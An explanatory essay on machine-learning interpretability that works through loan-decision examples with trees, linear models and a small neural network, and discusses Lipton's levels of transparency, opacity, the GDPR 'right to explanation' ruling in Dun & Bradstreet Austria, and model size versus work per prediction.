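# Why a transparent model can still be hard for a person to simulate

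## How decision trees, linear models and neural networks reach a prediction

A person may be unable to say what a predictive model will do even when its developer has published every line of it and each line is readable.

Interpretability research, a part of machine learning, studies whether people can understand the models they use. Papers in the field have often assumed that linear models are understandable and deep neural networks are not. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, questioned that division, partly because a model of any kind can grow too big for a person to work through. Judging his argument requires some knowledge of how each kind of model turns an input into a prediction, which involves only comparisons, multiplications and additions.

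A model takes in features and produces a prediction. A feature is a single input variable, such as a person's age or the number of times a word occurs in an email. According to Google's teaching material, a simple project can use one feature and a sophisticated one can use millions. The prediction is the model's output for one set of feature values, such as a price, a probability, or a yes or no.

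Developers train a model by giving a program past cases with known outcomes. The program adjusts the model's internal numbers or tests until the model's predictions come close to those outcomes. For neural networks, Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* describes a repeated cycle in which the system predicts, measures the error and changes the numbers to reduce it. Once training stops, the model is a fixed procedure that anyone could in principle carry out with pencil and paper.

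Lipton lists features that the American credit-scoring company FICO uses, including the average age of a person's accounts, the debt ratio, the number of late payments and the number of accounts in good standing. An imaginary applicant, Ana, has accounts that are six years old on average, has borrowed 45 per cent of the credit open to her (her debt ratio), has paid late once, and has four accounts in good standing.

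### A decision tree

A decision tree is a set of tests in which the answer to one test determines which test comes next. Here is an invented one for loans:

1. Does the applicant have three or more late payments? If yes, refuse. If no, go to test 2.
2. Is the debt ratio above 40 per cent? If no, approve. If yes, go to test 3.
3. Are the accounts at least five years old on average? If yes, approve. If no, refuse.

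Ana has one late payment, so she goes on to test 2. Her debt ratio is 45 per cent, so she goes on to test 3, where she is approved because of her six-year average.

The terms come from drawing the tests as an upside-down tree, and the decision-forest pages of Google's *Machine Learning Glossary* define most of them. Every test and every end point is a node. The first test, at the top, is the root. Each end point is a leaf, which holds a prediction. The number inside a test, such as the 40 in test 2, is its threshold. This tree has seven nodes, of which three are tests and four are leaves. Two leaves predict approval and two predict refusal.

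An input's path is the sequence of tests it passes through from the root to a leaf. Ana's path has three tests. An applicant with five late payments has a path of one test, because the root test leads directly to a refusal, without a test of the debt ratio. A tree's depth is the number of tests on its longest path, so this tree has depth three.

A person doesn't have to choose the 40 per cent threshold, because the training routine can set it. At each node, the routine looks for the best test, usually the one that most cleanly separates past borrowers who repaid from those who did not, and then repeats the search within each resulting group. The procedure for using the finished tree is the same whether it has a handful of tests or many thousands.

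A rule list, which is closely related to a decision tree, is a series of if-then rules in a fixed order. The first rule that fits the case supplies the prediction. The loan tree converts directly into a rule list.

### A linear model

A linear model has no branches. It multiplies each feature by a number, its weight, and adds up the results together with a constant, the bias. To turn the total into a yes or no, the model compares it with a threshold. Jurafsky and Martin (2024), in *Speech and Language Processing*, give the rule with the threshold at zero. For features x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and bias b:

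score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b

The output is 1 (approval) if the score is above zero and 0 otherwise. With invented weights and a bias of 1, Ana's score is as follows.

| Feature | Ana's value | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late payments | 1 | −2 | −2.0 |
| Debt ratio (per cent) | 45 | −0.1 | −4.5 |
| Average age of accounts (years) | 6 | 0.5 | 3.0 |
| Accounts in good standing | 4 | 0.8 | 3.2 |
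| Bias | | | 1.0 |
| **Score** | | | **0.7** |

The score is above zero, so Ana gets her loan again. The linear model uses all four features for every applicant, while the tree has no test on the number of accounts in good standing. In the linear model, one feature can also make up for another. A second late payment would lower Ana's score to −1.3 and she would be refused the loan, but four more years of account history would bring the score back to 0.7. In the tree, a second late payment would not change Ana's result, and an applicant with three late payments is refused however long their history.

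Lenders often want a probability rather than a yes-or-no decision. Logistic regression, which FICO uses according to Lipton, produces one by applying the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−score)), which converts any score to a number between 0 and 1. A score of zero becomes 0.5, and Ana's 0.7 becomes about 0.67. This step comes after the weighted sum and doesn't change how it is calculated. FICO also divides its features into bins, so the model has a separate yes-or-no input, with its own weight, for each range of the debt ratio. A model described as having four features can therefore have many more than four weights.

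### A neural network

A neural network is built from units. Like a linear model, each unit takes a weighted sum of its inputs and adds a bias. It then applies a function to the result, most commonly the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units.

Jurafsky and Martin work through a network with two hidden ReLU units, and a small loan-office problem shows what it can do. Suppose a lender wants a flag whenever the application form and the credit file disagree about whether the applicant has a mortgage. Let x₁ be 1 if the form mentions a mortgage and 0 if not, and let x₂ be the same for the file. The network is:

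- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)
- h₂ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1)
- output = h₁ − 2h₂

An output of 1 means a flag. If both documents mention a mortgage, h₁ is 2 and h₂ is 1, so the output is 2 − 2 = 0 and there is no flag. If only one document mentions it, h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, so the output is 1.

The ReLU affects the output when neither document mentions a mortgage. The sum inside h₂ is then −1, which the ReLU turns into zero, so the output is correctly 0. Without the ReLU, the output would be 0 − 2 × (−1) = 2, and the network would flag an application with nothing wrong with it.

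No linear model with a threshold can do this job, whatever its weights. To leave (0, 0) unflagged, b must be at most zero. To flag (1, 0) and (0, 1), w₁ + b and w₂ + b must both be positive, so their sum, w₁ + w₂ + 2b, is positive. Since b is at most zero, w₁ + w₂ + b is positive too, and the model flags (1, 1), where the documents agree. Jurafsky and Martin credit Minsky and Papert (1969) with the proof that a single unit of this kind fails here. Two hidden units are enough to solve the problem.

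In this network, a person can say what each hidden unit represents: h₁ counts the documents that mention a mortgage, and h₂ is 1 only when both do. Jurafsky and Martin specified the weights themselves. In real networks, training determines both the weights and what the hidden units represent. Larger networks have more units, arranged in layers that each take the previous layer's outputs as inputs. They still compute predictions with arithmetic, but can require a great deal of it.

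### Local and global

A question about a model can be local, concerning one input and small changes to it, or global, concerning the model's behaviour over all inputs.

Why the loan tree approved Ana, and what would have changed the result, is a local question that a person can answer by trying a few values on the tree. A third late payment would have led to refusal, and so would accounts averaging four years instead of six. Her debt ratio made no difference, because she would be approved at test 2 if it were below the threshold and at test 3 if it were above.

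The debt ratio does affect the tree's decision for some applicants. A second applicant, Ben, has no late payments, a debt ratio of 30 per cent and accounts only two years old, and the tree approves him at test 2. If his debt ratio rose to 45 per cent, he would go on to test 3 and fail it. The debt ratio therefore makes no difference to Ana's result but decides Ben's, and both statements are correct as local statements about one applicant.

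Answering the global question of whom the tree approves in general requires all three tests and every branch. The tree approves everyone with fewer than three late payments who also has either a debt ratio of 40 per cent or less, or accounts at least five years old on average. The tree is small enough that this answer still fits in a sentence.

In a linear model, the local and global answers are more alike. One more late payment lowers the score by two points for Ana, Ben and anybody else. Whether this changes an approval to a refusal still depends on the rest of the application.

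Some writers use "global" more loosely. In *Methods Overview*, a chapter of a widely used interpretability textbook, Molnar (2025) applies the term to methods that describe a model's average behaviour across a dataset. An average is useful, but it doesn't fully describe the model's behaviour over all inputs, since a rule that affects one applicant in ten thousand will hardly change it.

### Reading a model, and explaining it afterwards

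The explanations so far come from reading the models themselves. Ana's path through the tree, the products in her linear score and the sums inside the network are the steps that produced each model's output. Lipton classifies this kind of understanding as transparency, which roughly means that a model's workings are open to inspection.

The alternative, usually called post-hoc explanation, is to leave the model as it is and use a separate procedure to explain it after training. The appeal is clearest with large networks. Molnar points out that a single prediction can involve millions of multiplications, which he thinks people have no chance of following. A post-hoc method doesn't require anyone to follow them, and as Lipton notes, it can be applied to an opaque model without reducing the model's accuracy.

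A counterfactual explanation identifies a change to the input that would have produced a different result. For example, Ana would have been refused if she had made three late payments. A saliency map marks the parts of an image that the output is most sensitive to. Other explanation methods show similar past cases, or use a second model trained to put reasons into words.

One common approach is to fit a surrogate model, a simpler model that imitates the complicated one, either everywhere or near one input. Lipton describes a version by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin that fits a linear model with few non-zero weights around a single case. In the mortgage network, an application with a mortgage on the form but not in the file has input (1, 0) and output 1. The linear formula x₁ − x₂ also gives 1 for this input, and both the formula and the network give 0 if either feature alone is changed. The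 formula therefore explains this one application exactly. The mortgage on the form is a reason for the flag, and a mortgage in the file would have removed it.

If both features change at once, to (0, 1), the formula gives −1 but the network gives 1. The surrogate describes the network's behavior only near one input and doesn't contain the network's rule. Saliency maps have the same weakness, and Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

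Post-hoc explanations also differ in how easily they can be checked against the model. Anyone can check the counterfactual about Ana by running the tree again with three late payments. A written explanation from a second model is harder to check. Lipton gives the example of a system that learned to explain a game-playing program's moves from explanations by human players. He observes that its explanations may misdescribe the program's decisions, however plausible they sound.

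A local explanation need not be post-hoc. Ana's path explains a single prediction, and it comes directly from the model. The two terms are easy to confuse because many post-hoc methods also explain one prediction at a time.

There is also no sharp line between reading a model and explaining it afterwards. In Molnar's example of a linear model, anyone can read the product of a feature's weight and value directly. Subtracting the average of that product over all applicants gives the Shapley value, which most people class as a post-hoc measure of how much each feature contributed. Ana's one late payment contributes −2 to her score. If the average applicant has two late payments, the average contribution is −4, so Ana's Shapley value for the feature is +2. Both figures are correct, even though her late payment counts against her in the first calculation and in her favour in the second.

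## Transparency and accessibility

Ana can check the lender's three-test tree in under a minute. If the lender replaced it with a tree of a million nodes and published that too, each test would be as readable as before, but Ana would have little hope of working out which applicants the lender approves. The larger tree is as transparent as the small one but far less accessible to her.

A model is transparent if people can inspect its inputs, parts and steps and find each intelligible. This depends on both the model and what its owner has disclosed, since outsiders cannot inspect a decision tree that a lender keeps secret. A disclosure is accessible to a person for a particular task if they can use it to do that task with the knowledge, time and tools they have.

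Changing any one of the four can change the answer. Ana can work out her own score in a few minutes from the weights of the linear credit model, but someone who never learned to multiply negative numbers can't. To find out whether the model refuses older applicants more often than younger ones, even a statistician would need data on the applicants as well as the weights. The form of the disclosure matters too. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019), a survey of about 400 publications, cites a study in which people estimated outcomes correctly 10 per cent of the time from probabilities and 46 per cent of the time from natural frequencies (statements such as "7 in every 100 borrowers").

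Simulatability requires a person to work out the model's output themselves rather than run the model on a computer. If running it were allowed, a person could get the output for any input from any published model, however large, and almost every model would count as accessible. For some tasks, though, such as checking a counterfactual, running the model is enough.

Other writers have also moved the question away from the model alone. Zerilli, in *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, defines interpretability as a property of explanations and not of systems, which allows one system to have a good explanation and a bad one. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues include an audience in their definition of explainability, because the same details can be clear to one reader and useless to another. (They use the word "accessibility" for something else, the goal of letting non-expert users take part in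 improving a model.)

### Lipton's three levels

Lipton distinguishes three levels of transparency, according to whether the thing to understand is the whole model, its parts or its training.

Lipton writes that, in the strictest sense, a model is simulatable if a person can contemplate the entire model at once. In his more practical version, a person can take the input and the model's parameters and, in "reasonable" time, go through every calculation that leads to the prediction.

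A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has its own intuitive explanation. A node in a medical decision tree has such an explanation if it corresponds to a plain description, such as all patients with a diastolic blood pressure over 150. A model with anonymous or heavily processed inputs is not decomposable, however small it is.

Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model leads to a single solution, even on a dataset nobody has seen yet. Lipton wrote in 2016 that deep neural networks had no such guarantee, and that researchers did not understand why their training methods worked well.

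Only simulatability depends on how much a person can manage. Lipton concedes that "reasonable" is subjective, but he thinks human cognition is limited enough that people would disagree by only several orders of magnitude. Decomposability requires each part to make sense to a human reader, but it doesn't limit the number of parts, so a tree with a million plain-language tests would still be decomposable. Algorithmic transparency requires a proof about the training routine, which can be given without reading the finished model. Lipton classes simulatability as a kind of transparency, but it fits more naturally under accessibility because the result depends on who is simulating the model and how long they have.

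A model can be transparent at one level and not at another. A linear model with a great many features is too large for a person to simulate, though its weights can still be readable. If the features are few but elaborate, the model is no longer decomposable, but a person may still be able to calculate its output by hand. Accuracy often gives developers a reason to accept elaborate features. Lipton reports that on one set of clinical records, linear models came close to the accuracy of neural networks only with hand-engineered inputs.

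A readable part of a model also doesn't always mean what it appears to mean. Lipton gives the example of a linear model of flu risk. The weight on vaccination is easy to read, but it may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and weak immunity. Vaccinated people may be more likely to catch flu simply because doctors vaccinate the frail first.

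Barredo Arrieta and colleagues kept Lipton's three terms but nested them, so that a simulatable model must also be decomposable and algorithmically transparent. In their example, a small decision tree with familiar features is simulatable, and a person needs no mathematics to find its prediction. A bigger tree is no longer simulatable but is still decomposable. If it grows further and its features become complicated, only algorithmic transparency remains. Their survey also shifts the meaning of that last term from understanding how training works towards understanding how the model gets from input to output. Belle and Papantonis (2020) use this newer sense in *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*. They describe a program that finds the most similar past case and copies its label, a procedure anyone can understand whether or not they could search through the cases.

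The nesting makes sense if simulating a model means thinking and reasoning about it as a whole, since a person would then surely need to know what its inputs stand for. But it also produces some odd results. A schoolchild could run the mortgage network, which has two hidden units. The survey treats multi-layer neural networks as a class as failing all three levels, so this one would not count as simulatable. A three-test tree with anonymous features would not count either, although anyone can find its output in seconds. Lipton's looser arrangement is better suited to asking what a particular person can do with a particular model, because it allows each ability to be present without the others.

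### From seeing every step to following the whole

It is tempting to think that full disclosure settles the matter. The reasoning goes like this:

1. In a transparent model, every step is visible.
2. Whoever can see every step can follow the whole.
3. So whoever has a transparent model in front of them can understand it.

The first premise is close to a definition. The second is much less certain, because a person who can follow any one step may not be able to follow all of them, just as someone who can read any book in a large library can't read every book in it.

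A developer might publish every weight of a neural network. If the network has a billion weights, a person doing one multiplication a second, day and night, would need about 32 years to use each weight once, and would still not know what most of them represented. A defender of the argument can fairly reply that such a network was never transparent, since people can see its parts but not understand them.

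That reply doesn't work for the tree with a million nodes. Even if each test is as plain as "Is the debt ratio above 40 per cent?", the tree has about half a million of them. At five seconds per test, Ana would need 87 eight-hour days to read them all once, and she would then have to combine them into an account of whom the lender approves. Belle and Papantonis make the same point about rules, that a model can consist entirely of simple ones and still have too many to work through in one's head. Lipton allows for two measures of simulatability, the size of the model and the work per prediction, and the second may be small for Ana because her own path through the tree may be short. But the second premise is false when the question is how the lender treats applicants in general.

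The premise is hard to dispute if "can follow" means "could follow, given unlimited time and memory". But the conclusion is then only about an imaginary reader who never tires or forgets, unlike applicants, regulators and judges.

The small tree with anonymous features is a problem for a different reason. Suppose the lender publishes the original loan tree with the names removed, so that it tests whether x₁₇ is at least 3, x₄ is above 40, and x₉ is at least 5. Ana's values are 1, 45 and 6, and she reaches the correct answer as quickly as before. She can also tell that an x₉ below 5 would have led to refusal. But she doesn't know what x₉ is, so she can't notice if the credit bureau recorded it wrongly or work out how to keep it from falling below 5. Extra time wouldn't solve this problem, but a single page listing the feature names would.

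To be true, the second premise would therefore have to say that a person can follow a model if they can see every step, know what each step is about, and have the time and memory for as many steps as their task requires. The conditions beyond seeing the steps depend on the reader and the task, and no developer can meet them all by publishing the model.

### Three accounts of opacity

In a 2016 article on how machine-learning systems "think", Jenna Burrell divided opacity into three kinds by cause. A company or government may keep a model secret. A reader may lack the technical education to understand the code. Or the model may be so large, and its mathematics so unlike human reasoning, that even an expert with the complete code cannot follow it. Only the first kind is a lack of disclosure, since in the other two the person has the code but it is inaccessible to them.

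The causes call for different remedies. In a passage reproduced by the website DataEthics, Burrell recommends some combination of audits, more transparent alternatives such as open-source software, and education, and expects no single tool to be enough. For example, publishing code doesn't help people who can't read it, and teaching them to program would still leave a tree with a million nodes too large for them to simulate.

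The philosopher Paul Humphreys had already described something like Burrell's third kind of opacity in scientists' computer simulations. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2008) calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowledge of it. The process is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. Like accessibility, these definitions refer to a particular person, but they do not refer to a task.

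The million-node tree is opaque to Ana today in Humphreys's sense, but perhaps not essentially opaque, since she could get through the tests in three months. A calculation with more steps than anyone could complete in a lifetime is more plausibly essentially opaque to humans. The abstract of *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* also distinguishes approaches concerned with what is possible in principle from those concerned with what is possible in practice. A person could in principle run any trained model by hand, but we can infer little from this about what they can do in an afternoon.

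*On Epistemic Opacity in Computing and the Division of Labor*, an essay on the history of the idea, treats Burrell's third kind of opacity as a variant of Humphreys's concept and reasonably criticizes Burrell for never defining opacity itself. It also notes that the cause of opacity may vary from person to person, and that policy should depend on the cause.

People can follow a model and still find it baffling. Selbst and Barocas (2018), in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines*, therefore separate inscrutable models from non-intuitive ones. Strandburg (2019), in *Rulemaking and Inscrutable Automatic Decision Tools*, quotes their definition of an inscrutable model as one whose decision rules are too complex, numerous and interdependent for people to comprehend. A model is non-intuitive when people can read the rule but cannot see why the model should use it.

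Lipton describes an example from work by Caruana and colleagues (2015). A model trained to predict deaths from pneumonia predicted a lower risk for patients who also had asthma. This rule is simple enough for a doctor to apply instantly, but it looks absurd. Patients with asthma had died less often because they had received more aggressive treatment, and nothing in the model shows this. Using the model to decide who needs urgent care could have denied patients with asthma the treatment that had lowered their risk.

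The two problems need different kinds of information. A clear description of a model's rules is enough to deal with inscrutability, but Selbst and Barocas argue that finding out why the rules are what they are requires looking at how the model was developed. They observe that critics usually rely on intuition to get from describing a model to judging it, without acknowledging the step. Intuition is a weak guide here because machine learning is valued partly for finding patterns nobody would have guessed. They also think that existing laws, including the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), and technical research on explanation focus almost entirely on inscrutability. A model could pass the strictest test of simulatability and still have the second problem.

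### A clerk who gets every answer right

A clerk in the lender's back office could be given a neural network printed on paper, with a hundred inputs, three thousand weights and no labels. Each morning the clerk receives a slip with a hundred numbers on it. At ten seconds per multiplication, the clerk needs a little over eight hours to calculate the network's output, and always does so correctly.

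The clerk can simulate this model if a working day counts as reasonable time. But the clerk does not know that the slips describe people who want loans, cannot say which of the hundred numbers mattered most, and cannot predict an answer before finishing the sums. Being able to simulate the model in this way should not count as understanding it.

The clerk has some understanding of each answer, having followed every operation that led to it. But the clerk does not know what the numbers represent, or how the output depends on the input in general, and so cannot predict an answer without doing the arithmetic. Labels on the inputs would help the clerk understand what the numbers represent, but would not explain what the hidden units represent or what would happen to an applicant with one more late payment.

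The clerk meets one of Lipton's two descriptions of simulatability by going through every calculation, but not the other, because the clerk never contemplates the whole model at once. Lipton also says that a person who fully understands a model should be able to do the calculation. That makes being able to do the calculation necessary for understanding, but not sufficient. The clerk's ability to calculate without understanding is therefore consistent with Lipton's claim, but it shows that correct simulation doesn't prove understanding.

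Whether a person needs to simulate a model depends on how much understanding the task requires. Nobody could calculate a score by hand in reasonable time from a linear model with ten thousand features, but anyone who finds the weight on late payments can tell how much one more late payment would lower an applicant's score. Similarly, programmers who prove that a sorting program will put any list in order know that it will correctly sort a million names, without having to sort the names themselves.

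People also deal with one another, and colleagues learn what to expect of each other, without anything like simulation. Lipton remarks that human beings have none of his three forms of transparency. We give reasons for our decisions, but the process that produces the reasons may be separate from the one that produced the decision.

So being able to simulate a model is neither enough for understanding it nor always necessary. Simulation is still the most useful test of accessibility because researchers can check the answers. They can give a person an input, ask what the model will do, and compare the reply with the model's actual output. A person's claim to understand the model is much harder to check. The clerk's example suggests adding questions that the person must answer without redoing the whole calculation, such as what would happen if one value changed.

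### The formula and the phone contract

The difference between showing a calculation and explaining it matters in European law. Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR lets a person subject to a fully automated decision demand "meaningful information about the logic involved". In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the European Union had to decide what that information must include.

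An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer, called CK in the judgment, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit-assessment company Dun & Bradstreet Austria found that she was not creditworthy enough. When CK sought an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her "equal weighting". The information it sent her, including a score, suggested that her credit standing was very good. An Austrian federal court ruled in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not explained enough, and CK then asked an administrative court in Vienna to enforce the ruling.

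The Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what information the company had to give CK. The expert listed the personal data that went into the assessment, the mathematical formula, the value CK received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let CK check this information, the expert also wanted a list of the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. This is roughly what a person needs to simulate the model. With the formula, the intervals and her own data, CK could in principle have recalculated her score.

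The Court of Justice held that the GDPR gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how automated decision-making works and of its result. Under paragraph 59 of the judgment, a company cannot meet the requirements just by handing over a complicated formula, or by setting out in detail every step the automated process went through, because neither is a "sufficiently concise and intelligible explanation".

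In the second of those rulings, the Court denied that seeing every step is enough for the person affected. A company could describe every step truthfully and completely and still fail to explain its decision.

The judges reached this view partly by comparing translations of the GDPR. The Dutch and Portuguese versions refer to useful information, the Romanian to relevant information, and the Spanish and Polish to important information. The English "meaningful" and the German *aussagekräftig* can also suggest that the information is easy to understand. The Court decided that these meanings complement one another. It also relied on the purpose of the right, which is to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it. That is a task in the sense used above, and the Court judged the disclosure by whether a person could perform it.

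A company must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied", however complex they are, so that the person can understand which of their data it used. *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a Court of Justice of the European Union press release that does not bind the judges, adds that the person must be able to understand how the company used that data.

The Court suggested that the Vienna judges might find it sufficient for the company to tell CK how far a change in her personal data "would have led to a different result". She could use that information without running the model or seeing the formula, and it would probably help her more than the formula if she wanted to know what had counted against her.

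Its weakness is that CK would have to take the company's word for it. The Vienna court had argued that only the expert's full list would allow anyone to verify what the company said, and CK had good reason to want verification, because the company had sent her a favourable score and then rated her a bad risk. The Court of Justice addressed that contradiction by requiring the company to explain how it had reached the unfavourable result. It did not include the formula in the minimum that CK must receive, but it did not prohibit the company from providing one either, because its objection was to a formula given without an intelligible explanation.

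The judgment leaves another way for the details to be disclosed. If a company believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the individual may see. The Court held that the GDPR does not allow a blanket rule like Austria's, which normally denied access whenever it would compromise a trade secret. A judge may therefore receive a formula that would have meant little to CK, and can appoint an expert to work through it.

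## Size of the model and work per prediction

Lipton allows for two measures of simulatability: the size of the model and the work needed for one prediction. He separates them because the number of nodes in a decision tree may grow much faster than the length of the path from root to leaf. Size suits a court-appointed expert who may have to examine all of a lender's model, while work per prediction suits an applicant who wants to check her own refusal and needs only the part of the model that produced it.

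Model size and work per prediction are both easy to count. Size is the number of tests or weights in the model, and work per prediction is the number of tests or multiplications that one input requires. Slack and co-authors use a similar count of operations in their experiments on people. Most people find comparing two numbers easier than multiplying them, so these counts are better for comparing two trees than for comparing a tree with a linear model.

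Researchers don't always distinguish a model's size from the work each prediction takes. *Interpretability with Accurate Small Models* (2019) defines the size of a linear model as the number of features with non-zero weights, but the size of a tree as its depth, which measures work. By contrast, *Decision Trees with Short Explainable Rules*, by Souza, Cicalese and colleagues, lists a tree's size and the depth of its leaves as separate influences on its interpretability.

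### Trees

In a full tree of depth d, every prediction follows a path of exactly d tests. The tree has one test at the root, two on the next level, four on the level after that, and so on, which makes 1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2^(d−1) = 2^d − 1 tests, with 2^d leaves below them. Each extra level therefore adds one test to each prediction and roughly doubles the size of the tree.

| Depth | Tests in the full tree | Leaves | Tests for one prediction |
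|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 16 | 4 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 1,024 | 10 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 1,048,576 | 20 |

*The Value of Prediction in Identifying the Worst-Off* (2025), which deals with predicting long-term unemployment, lists as advantages of a tree of depth four that it fits on a single sheet of paper and is easy to explain to case workers. Google's *Overfitting and pruning* gives depth ten as an example of a cap meant to stop the tree from fitting noise in the training data. A full tree of depth 20, printed at fifty tests to a page, would fill almost 21,000 pages. But someone who wanted one prediction, and had a page reference after each test, would read only twenty lines, which takes under two minutes at five seconds a line.

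The saving comes from what *A Survey of Neural Trees* (2022) calls conditional computation. Each answer rules out part of the tree, so a person can skip the tests there. In a full tree, the answer at the root rules out half of the tree. "Soft" trees lack this advantage because an input goes partly down both branches of every test and the prediction blends the results. A soft tree of depth 20 would need all of its roughly one million tests for every prediction.

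Trained trees are rarely full. A tree with L leaves always has L − 1 tests, but its longest path can have anywhere from about log₂ L to L − 1 tests. In the most lopsided tree, every test has a leaf on one side and the rest of the tree on the other, which makes the tree a rule list. If only the last of a thousand rules fits an applicant, a person has to check all thousand to make the prediction. Lipton says that unwieldy rule lists and deep decision trees may be less transparent than a compact neural network. A rule list can be large and also require many tests per prediction, whereas the main problem with a deep, bushy tree is its size.

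Some common judgements about trees also depend on whether we count size or work per prediction. Narayanan, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *How do Humans Understand Explanations from Machine Learning Systems?*, find it hard to imagine that a person would find a tree of 5,000 nodes as interpretable as one of five, "for any reasonable notion of interpretable". They are surely right, but the larger tree is a thousand times the size and takes perhaps only six times the work. The longest path in a five-node tree has two tests, and the longest in a well-balanced tree of about 5,000 nodes has twelve. Barredo Arrieta and colleagues are going by size when they say that a tree stops being simulatable as it grows. Judged by work per prediction, even the tree of depth 20 would count as simulatable.

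Combining trees also adds work. A random forest runs an input through many trees and pools their predictions. *Learning Optimal Fair Classification Trees* (2022) rates a forest of 100 trees as low on simulatability, because a person can't keep track of decisions pooled from so many trees. If each tree had depth ten, one prediction would take 1,000 tests, or nearly an hour and a half at five seconds per test.

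### What someone at a leaf knows

Suppose Ana's lender uses the full tree of depth 20, and she follows her path to an approval. She knows that the lender approves everybody who gives the same twenty answers, and that the features missing from her path had no effect on her result. Her path alone doesn't show whether all twenty answers were needed to determine that result.

She hasn't seen the other 1,048,555 tests, so she doesn't know what share of applicants the lender approves or whether another path tests age or postcode. She also can't tell which of her answers affected the outcome, because the branch she didn't take at any given test may lead only to approvals.

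How much this ignorance matters depends on what Ana wants. Sun, Wang and Rudin argue in *Improving Decision Sparsity* (2024) that the size of the whole model has little relevance to decisions, since a person subject to a decision doesn't care about variables that played no part in it. That seems right if Ana wants to check that the credit bureau recorded her data correctly, but wrong if she suspects the lender treats people like her worse than others, because the evidence for that is on other people's paths. A regulator nearly always needs to see those other paths too.

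### Linear models and inputs full of zeros

A linear model with p features has p weights and a bias, and a prediction takes p multiplications. Every prediction uses all the weights, so the work grows with the size of the model. With 10,000 features, a person who takes ten seconds per multiplication would spend almost 28 hours multiplying for one prediction.

In *ML interpretability*, a philosophical study of simple models, Räz (2024) accepts that people may lose their overall grasp of a linear model with very many inputs even if they fully understand how linear models work, but he replies that this is true of every kind of model. He also points out that a small decision tree is easy to grasp however many features the data has, because a reader can ignore any feature the tree doesn't test. The same is true of a sparse linear model, in which most weights are zero.

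A person can also skip a nonzero weight if its input is zero. For example, a spam filter might have a vocabulary of 50,000 words, with a weight for each word and features that count how often each one occurs in a message. In a message of twelve different words, 49,988 features are zero, so the score is the bias plus twelve weights. A person with an alphabetical list of the weights can look up those twelve in a few minutes.

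Credit models with binned features, like FICO's, can work the same way. A model with four features and ten bins per feature would have forty weights, but scoring an applicant would use only four of them, one for the bin the applicant falls into on each feature.

This depends on zero meaning "absent". Developers often centre their features, which means subtracting from each one its average in the training data. If mⱼ is the average count of word j, the score becomes

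score = b + w₁(x₁ − m₁) + w₂(x₂ − m₂) + … + wₙ(xₙ − mₙ)

A word that doesn't occur in the message now contributes −wⱼmⱼ instead of zero. This is tiny for a rare word, but 49,988 words are absent. If the products wⱼmⱼ averaged just 0.0001, the absent words would together lower the score by about 5, which could easily outweigh the contribution of the twelve words present. A person using this formula has to go through the entire vocabulary.

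The developer can fix this with a line of algebra, by multiplying out the brackets:

score = (b − w₁m₁ − w₂m₂ − … − wₙmₙ) + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Everything in the bracket is the same for every message, so the developer can add it up once and publish the total as the new bias. A reader of a twelve-word message then needs only thirteen numbers again. The two versions make identical predictions but suggest different reasons for them. In the centred version, a message can get a high spam score partly because it lacks words that are common in honest mail. In the other version, the effect of those missing words is included in the bias. The same choice of baseline made Ana's late payment count as −2 in one calculation and +2 in another.

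### What-if questions

Often a person doesn't want to recompute a prediction but to know how it would change if one or a few input values changed. In a linear model the answer takes one multiplication. If feature j goes up by δ, every other term in the sum stays as it was, and the score moves by

wⱼ(xⱼ + δ) − wⱼxⱼ = wⱼδ

whatever the other values are. To find out whether the decision changes too, the person also needs the margin, the distance between the score and the threshold. Ana's score was 0.7 and the threshold is zero. If one of her four accounts in good standing no longer counted, she would lose 0.8 and be below the threshold. If her debt ratio rose by seven points, she would lose exactly 0.7, and since approval requires a score above zero, the lender would refuse her. Neither calculation involves the other three features. With 10,000 features it would be just as short, provided that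 the lender had told her the score.

According to Räz, linear models are distinctive because the same change in an input has the same effect everywhere, so someone who knows how the model behaves at one point knows how it behaves at all of them. He is writing about models that output a number, and in a credit model only the score has this property. Another late payment always lowers the score by 2, but it lowers Ana's probability from 0.67 to 0.21, and that of an applicant with a score of 5 from 0.99 to 0.95. With binned features, a rise in the debt ratio has no effect until the ratio crosses the edge of a bin, and then one weight replaces another.

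In a tree, many what-if questions need no work. If the feature isn't on the path, or if its new value stays on the same side of every threshold there, the prediction can't change. But if the change flips a test, the input leaves the path at that point and enters a subtree that the person has never looked at. In the full tree of depth 20, flipping the root test leads into a subtree with 524,287 tests. The person has to follow only one new path through it, of at most nineteen more tests, but can't infer the answer from the old path. The answer also doesn't carry over to other people, because, according to Räz, a tree's behaviour in one region can't be inferred from its behaviour in another. In the original loan tree, a debt ratio on the other side of 40 per cent made no difference to Ana but meant that Ben didn't get his loan.

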